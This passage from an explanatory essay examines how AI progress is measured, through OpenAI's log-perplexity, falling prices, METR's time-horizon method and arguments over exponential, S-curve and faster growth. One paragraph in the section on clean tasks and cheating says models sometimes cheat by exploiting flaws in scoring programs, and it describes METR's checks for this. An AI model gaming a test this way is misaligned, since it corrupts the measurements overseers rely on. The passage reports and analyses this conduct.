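Researchers can also measure a language model before it becomes a product. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the same quantity as in the names example, but averaged over all the tokens in a text it hasn't seen. This average is also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

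Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, together with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. The essay links some of the values to abilities that appeared at about the same time:

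| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New ability, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |

OpenAI expects further abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the published values. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five to six months.

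This shape is surprising because, in experiments with a fixed method, loss follows a power law, L = L₀ + a/Cᵇ, where C is now compute, L₀ is a floor, and a and b are constants. If compute grows by the same factor each year, the gap between loss and floor also shrinks by a constant factor, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. A sudden sevenfold increase must have another cause, such as a jump in compute, better methods or a measurement fault. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

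The measurement may be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions that the researcher Toby Ord worries about an artefact, and that OpenAI has only a small amount of test text, though thezvi doubts that this explains the result. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 5. Its average loss per token is 1 if it is cut into five tokens and 1.25 if it is cut into four, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If the newer tokenizer uses longer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for that, the chart understates progress between GPT-4 and its successors, and progress before 2026 was less flat than it appears.

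Comparisons between companies run into the same problem. Microsoft could report a directly comparable value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the test text. For other companies, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text, since that number doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

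Loss has a true zero, which would mean perfect prediction. But part of any text is unpredictable, so the real floor is higher, and nobody knows what it is. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5, but only 19% if it is 0.1. OpenAI expects smaller drops near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, equal drops in loss don't represent equal gains in capability. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has a proper unit and is somewhat related to intelligence, but isn't proportional to it.

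Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning has made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet the ECI rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone, and a forecaster who watched only perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

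In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress perplexity misses. He studied reasoning models with public weights, whose perplexity anyone can measure. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones had higher ECI scores, and these scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (with a range of 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or web text. Perplexity therefore seems to miss about half of the improvement in open models, though Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading closed models.

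### The price of a fixed level of performance

Prices are a useful cross-check because they are measured in dollars. An analyst picks a level of performance, such as a benchmark score, and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. OpenAI considers a 40-fold annual drop in this price a reasonable estimate for recent years. At that rate, the price halves about every 2.3 months. Work that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 in a year and about 6 cents in two. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

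A 40-fold fall in price means the same thing however intelligence is scaled, so if prices kept falling by the same factor each year, the fall would be exponential in the strict sense. But this measure shares some faults of the benchmark that defines the performance level. If companies tune cheap models to a popular test, the price of a given score will fall faster than the price of equally good work. Companies can also cut prices by accepting a lower profit, without any technical progress.

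Price also doesn't measure how good the best models are, because the analyst has to choose a level of performance that some model has already reached. The best models could stop improving while prices kept falling 40-fold a year, which is what someone who thinks AI is limited by its programmers' skill would expect.

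## Task length as a measure of capability

The time horizon is the best-known evidence for the claim that AI is improving exponentially. The strength of that evidence depends on how METR converts thousands of test runs into a number of hours.

### From test runs to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method, which uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

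To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

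Each model then tries each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Every run counts as either a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task of length t, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. The fit gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

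Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An eight-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−0.6) ≈ 35%. Since σ equals 0.8 at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below four hours, or about 48 minutes.

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
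| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon here is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models they tested. The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

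A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of roughly the length of its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task also counts as long only if its parts depend on each other. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

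METR's time horizon is of little use for testing the claim that AI is limited by its programmers' skill. METR designs its tasks for skilled people to complete, so a model could pass all of them and have a very long horizon without surpassing good engineers in anything except speed.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days over this period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

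The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. The reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32, but it gave up too early more often. Some of the growth in the horizon therefore came from models recovering from their mistakes, which matters more the longer a task is.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 73 new tasks, 15 fewer old ones and changes to another 53. That made 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time now depended quite a lot on the suite and the starting year:

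| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two suites covered slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the faster trend to changes in individual estimates. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. This makes the popular figure of 89 days less certain.

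In March, METR (2026) corrected another mistake, this time in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at 89 days per doubling.

The main results look like this. The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are those of January 2026, before the correction.

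| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
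| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ends. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so that model's entry is best read as a lower bound.

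METR responded with a harder suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is presumably for a 50% success rate.

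Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would pass a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the new rate, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

### Errors in the human times

All of these horizons depend on the human times, which METR's fit treats as exact. Some of those times come from only one or two attempts, and others are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

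The horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's human times are systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because if half the people who try a task fail, it is harder than the successful half's times suggest.

Even errors this large need not change the doubling time, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If the true task lengths are all 2.3 times the recorded ones, horizons of one, two and four hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and they still double on the same dates. At the latest rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. A forecast of when models will manage a month-long project would be wrong by that much, which is tolerable.

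An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but doesn't have the data to check. If the recorded times are right for ten-minute tasks, but a typical professional would need 20 hours for a task recorded as ten hours, then going from the shorter task to the longer one takes 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9. The true doubling time would then be about 15% shorter than the published one. If METR instead overestimates the length of its longest tasks, the true doubling time is longer than published. This is a real possibility, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite.

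### Clean tasks, long tasks and cheating

Even if the timing were perfect, the tasks could be the wrong ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin finds it hard to say what the chart shows of any substance. He calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work supports his criticism of the tasks. Software has to be able to score every answer, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. No task involves other agents who act independently, and very few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

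Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is decent evidence that progress hadn't stalled on messy work. However, software can score even the messiest task in the suite, and METR later found that success drops substantially when scoring considers the overall quality of the work.

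They also gave models some of METR's own programming jobs. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A task that METR lists at ten hours might therefore take an insider half an hour to two hours. Witkin is right that a 40-hour horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's week a model could take over, but he hasn't shown that the horizon's growth is an illusion.

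In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. People and machines do find different things hard. In a later essay, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Within METR's suite, however, human time predicts difficulty well, with its logarithm accounting for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. So Marcus's objection mostly limits how far the result can be generalized beyond software.

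He also considers 50% a low bar, since the main trouble with these models has been reliability. METR usually replies that the 80% horizon follows the same trend at a lower level. But the fit has only two parameters, and METR (2026) says that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate. A model that improves on the longest tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it hasn't got worse at anything. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a then-record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR has too few tasks to estimate horizons confidently at 95% reliability or higher.

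The shortage of long tasks makes it hard to draw conclusions from METR's data. *How to game the METR plot* cites the original interval for Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and concludes that there isn't enough data. A reply in the discussion argues that many different curves fit the success rates and all give exponential growth. That supports an exponential trend in the past, but *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds four trends that fit METR's data equally well and disagree strongly about the future.

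A suite of short tasks can also hide progress. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, notes that agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) by February 2026. These jobs would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. Both jobs came with unusually precise specifications, so they're a poor guide to month-long work in general.

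Models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks, then has several people review suspicious runs and correct the scores. In its January revision, it also changed or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. Undetected cheating would make the measured trend too steep if newer models cheated more, and because there are so few long tasks, a handful of wrongly scored runs could shift a leading model's horizon. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished, which prevents companies from training their models on those tasks but not on similar ones.

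METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the time horizons differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Witkin, in a comment at Transformer, doubts that these other trends confirm anything. He argues that many of the human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, that the tasks are as unrealistic as the software ones, and that AI companies train hard for the same tests. He's right that shared flaws make the agreement between the trends weaker evidence. Work inside companies is a better check because nobody designed it as a test.

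### Real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is a large improvement in seven months, but it falls well short of what METR's numbers imply. With a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, a model should complete a three-hour task about 90% of the time. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half, and the rate varies widely between kinds of work.

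Some of the improvement may not be real. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rates overstate progress if researchers have learned what agents are good at, but understate it if they now trust agents with harder problems.

Naam finds gaps at 80% success of 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He estimates that agents reach that success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which implies that the benchmark horizons he compares them with are about nine hours and six hours. Naam derived those horizons from ECI scores with the rough five-point rule rather than measuring them. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure, the gap at OpenAI would be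 15-fold, although this compares October's agents with an older model.

The two sides may also count human hours differently. METR counts the hours of people who have never seen the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, the factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers applies, and it would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam expects a difference of up to tenfold and argues that his gaps are well beyond it. But METR's range extends to 18-fold and comes from a small set of jobs, so familiarity with the project could explain more of the gap than he allows.

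Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because some failures may be caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools rather than by the model. The adjustment works against his thesis by narrowing the gap, and he says that his main conclusions hold with or without it. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If 15% of the tasks given to the model with the four-hour horizon were impossible, whatever their length, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 48 minutes to about ten, while its 50% horizon would only drop from four hours to about 2.6. A small mistake about the share of impossible tasks could therefore change Naam's 33-fold gap considerably, and a comparison at 50% would be safer.

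The choice of threshold matters even more for his claim that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. A rough check is possible by drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale:

| OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
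|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern fits Naam's finding but qualifies it. At 50% success, the horizon on real work doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's new suite but still fast, while at 80% it barely grew. The agents got much better at hard tasks but still failed a fair number of easy ones, much like Opus 4.5 on METR's benchmark.

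A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If reliable performance on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the present benchmark level in a year and a half. At the pace in the table's 80% row, it would take around eight years.

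## Exponential, S-shaped or faster than exponential

Forecasts like these assume a fixed doubling time. The doubling time will lengthen if AI is approaching a limit and shorten if each advance speeds up the next. People have argued for all three shapes from the same METR data.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve,

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

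where K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness and t₀ is the date of the inflection, when h is exactly half of K. Its growth rate at any moment is r(1 − h/K), while an exponential keeps the rate r forever. At 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve therefore grows only 1% more slowly than the exponential. At the inflection it grows half as fast.

Suppose a time horizon of one hour doubles every four months at first. Here is how it would develop with no ceiling, with a distant one and with a near one:

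| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 400 hours | Ceiling of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 55 hours | 25 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 156 hours | 35 hours |

After 16 months, even the near ceiling has lowered the horizon by only about a quarter compared with exponential growth. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, so nobody would notice the difference. After 24 months the gap is 2.6-fold and a few good measurements would reveal it, but by then the horizon has passed its inflection point.

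Kwa and colleagues therefore consider it essentially impossible to predict from the early part of the curve whether or when the horizon will level off. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, an S-curve flattens, and faster-than-exponential growth gets steeper. The best evidence of an S-curve would be doubling times that keep getting longer over several generations of models. The test would have to include tasks that the best models still fail, or it couldn't measure later improvement.

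Knowing what drives the growth would also help. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, where a forecaster can estimate the ceiling from the number of people left to infect, but nobody has a comparable number for AI.

### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's two models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support levelling off about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, so if the curve is right, growth had already passed its fastest point.

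They also propose a two-part model, in which a language model's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base part covers what a model gains from more data, larger size and ordinary training. The reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Both parts follow S-curves over time, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. In the fitted model, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from base models were slowing when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising.

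For comparison, Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible curves called splines for the two parts. They report these errors:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two parts, both splines | 511.80 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,874.67 |

They support the two-part model with a theorem about the product of several equally steep S-curves whose inflections come at regular intervals. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but more slowly each time one of its components levels off. After the last inflection, it stays near its ceiling. Growth slows in steps because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. If four technologies each contribute one doubling a year, the product doubles four times a year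 at first, then three times, twice and once as they level off, and finally stops growing.

The theorem is correct, but it fits METR's data poorly because METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2024. The two-part model can accelerate because its reasoning boost starts near zero, but the theorem uses a simplified version that leaves this out.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies. If researchers keep finding new ones quickly enough, total progress needn't slow down. Astral Codex Ten describes how successive types of engine raised the airspeed record in this way until it stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to develop the next type. Ge and colleagues accept that future progress depends on whether there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and they leave that question to others.

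### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues concede that the table of errors, in which the single S-curve clearly does best, isn't a fair comparison. They chose the single S-curve to minimise squared error in the horizon itself, which is the quantity in the table, while METR chose its exponential to minimise error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models by a third method, to the results of individual test runs.

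A two-part model made of exponentials has the worst score in the table, with an error more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential. The difference in fitting method must be responsible, because the two-part model turns into METR's curve if its reasoning boost is set to zero, so it could hardly do worse if both were fitted the same way.

Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the largest values. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 square minutes of error, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, which METR then estimated at 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. If the error were measured in logarithms, the 10% miss would be small and the GPT-4 error would be infinite.

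A rough reconstruction of the single S-curve fits the 2025 models well but the earlier ones poorly. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve should therefore pass through about 103 minutes at its inflection in early June. That is half the ceiling, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. If the curve also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds, which is 90 times too short.

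Even for the recent models, the S-curve's advantage is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The errors in the table mean that the S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, while METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone runs from 81 to 411 minutes. This uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, so it makes sense to measure errors in logarithms. Someone who cares only about recent progress can drop the old models and still use logarithms for the rest.

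### How the S-curve did on later models

Ge and colleagues published on 9 February 2026, but their list of models doesn't include Claude Opus 4.5. In December, METR had estimated that model at 289 minutes on the same tasks, about 40% above the implied ceiling of 206 minutes. That estimate alone didn't disprove the ceiling, because METR's interval started at 110 minutes.

The next results were much further from the forecasts below, which all start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025. The S-curve is the rough reconstruction.

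| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 3.2 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 3.8 hours | 8 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 5.3 hours | 27 hours |
| Best measured model | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The single S-curve has failed as a forecast, although METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the measured values aren't strictly comparable with the forecasts. The first change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the S-curve's ceiling rose by as much, it would be 5.3 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's result. METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the unpublished tasks count, which is still above the adjusted ceiling.

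The two-part model allowed for more growth. Ge and colleagues found that it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, which would mean a time horizon of roughly six hours by then. If base ability has nearly levelled off and reasoning is at half its ceiling, the total can about double from there, to perhaps 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is also well beyond that.

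In February, the old seven-month exponential was almost as far off as the S-curve. Opus 4.6's result was more than three times the exponential's forecast, so these results favour a faster trend over the original one.

Astral Codex Ten ranks Ge and colleagues' forecast first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of years of official predictions that solar growth was about to level off. It accepts that every exponential ends eventually, and objects only to assuming that the end comes just when someone draws the curve. That's the right lesson, because a failed fit rules out only the ceiling it predicted for that date, and is little evidence for or against a ceiling at 400 hours.

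Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who know nothing about the causes of a trend assume it will last about as long again as it already has. Dating the trend from 2019 gives about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. If the current fast trend began in 2024, the same rule gives about two more years.

Ge and colleagues presented a later version at the ICML conference under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The stated goal in its abstract is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the argument supports that goal better than it supports the title.

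### The case for growth faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the next three take four, two and one, and infinitely many would fit into 16 months. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe one phase of its growth. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow such growth into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity.

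*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how these shapes could follow one another. While people do all the research, AI improves exponentially. As AI systems take over more of the research, each generation of models takes less time to develop, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the time per generation reaches a minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability reaches a limit. Fitting a curve to one phase would therefore give wrong predictions for the others.

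The main evidence for acceleration is METR's shorter doubling time since 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether this acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. This is a fairer test than Ge and colleagues' because it scores each curve only on data that wasn't used to fit it.

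Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Since Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, the steeper line means that the horizon switched from one exponential to a faster one. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so we can't tell from this test which kind of acceleration it was.

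The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them much for this setup. The other three measures mostly cover maths and programming, where software can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The speed-up may therefore be real but apply to a narrower range of tasks than readers would assume from the headline numbers.

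Some of the fast growth may also come from how time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed this easier range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so part of the fast growth in that period required little improvement in the models.

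It can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond the easy stretch in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The figure doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than the old trend.

The evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is weaker. *Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons for models answering without step-by-step reasoning. An exponential explains 87% of the variation in its data and a hyperbolic curve explains 82%. The date at which the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite also changes a lot with small amounts of noise. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits a curve that becomes infinite at some date to the METR data, and finds almost no information there about what that date would be.

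The choice of curve still matters a great deal for forecasts. In that analysis, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028 on an exponential curve and in November 2027 on a faster-than-exponential one. It reaches 125 years in July 2032 on the exponential curve and in December 2029 on the faster one. On the levelling-off curve, it almost never reaches a month.

### Gains that can happen only once

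A company can increase the resources for a new training method much faster than its total budget, but only while the method is a small part of that budget. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* uses this to explain the speed-up since 2024. The new method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's compute and grows 20-fold a year while total compute grows fourfold. Its share is 5% after one year and 25% after two. It can't keep growing at that rate for a third year, because its share would have to reach 125%.

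The post, written after METR's January 2026 update, therefore predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. This resembles Ge and colleagues' account of reasoning, except that growth returns to the older exponential instead of stopping. The gains from the faster period would remain, and two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven.

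The slowdown hadn't happened by November 2026, when the doubling time on METR's harder suite was about 3.6 months. This is some evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, since the forecast window extends to the end of 2027.

Individual jumps can also have one-off causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers why Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. Anthropic may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future progress forward without speeding up later progress.

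METR's investigation of Anthropic instead attributes about 80% of the company's roughly twofold speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up, but calls the 80% figure very uncertain. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the speed-up is partly a return to normal. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. These explanations can both be partly right, since spending covers more than compute. Outsiders can't check METR's explanation well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

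### What happens when inputs grow more slowly

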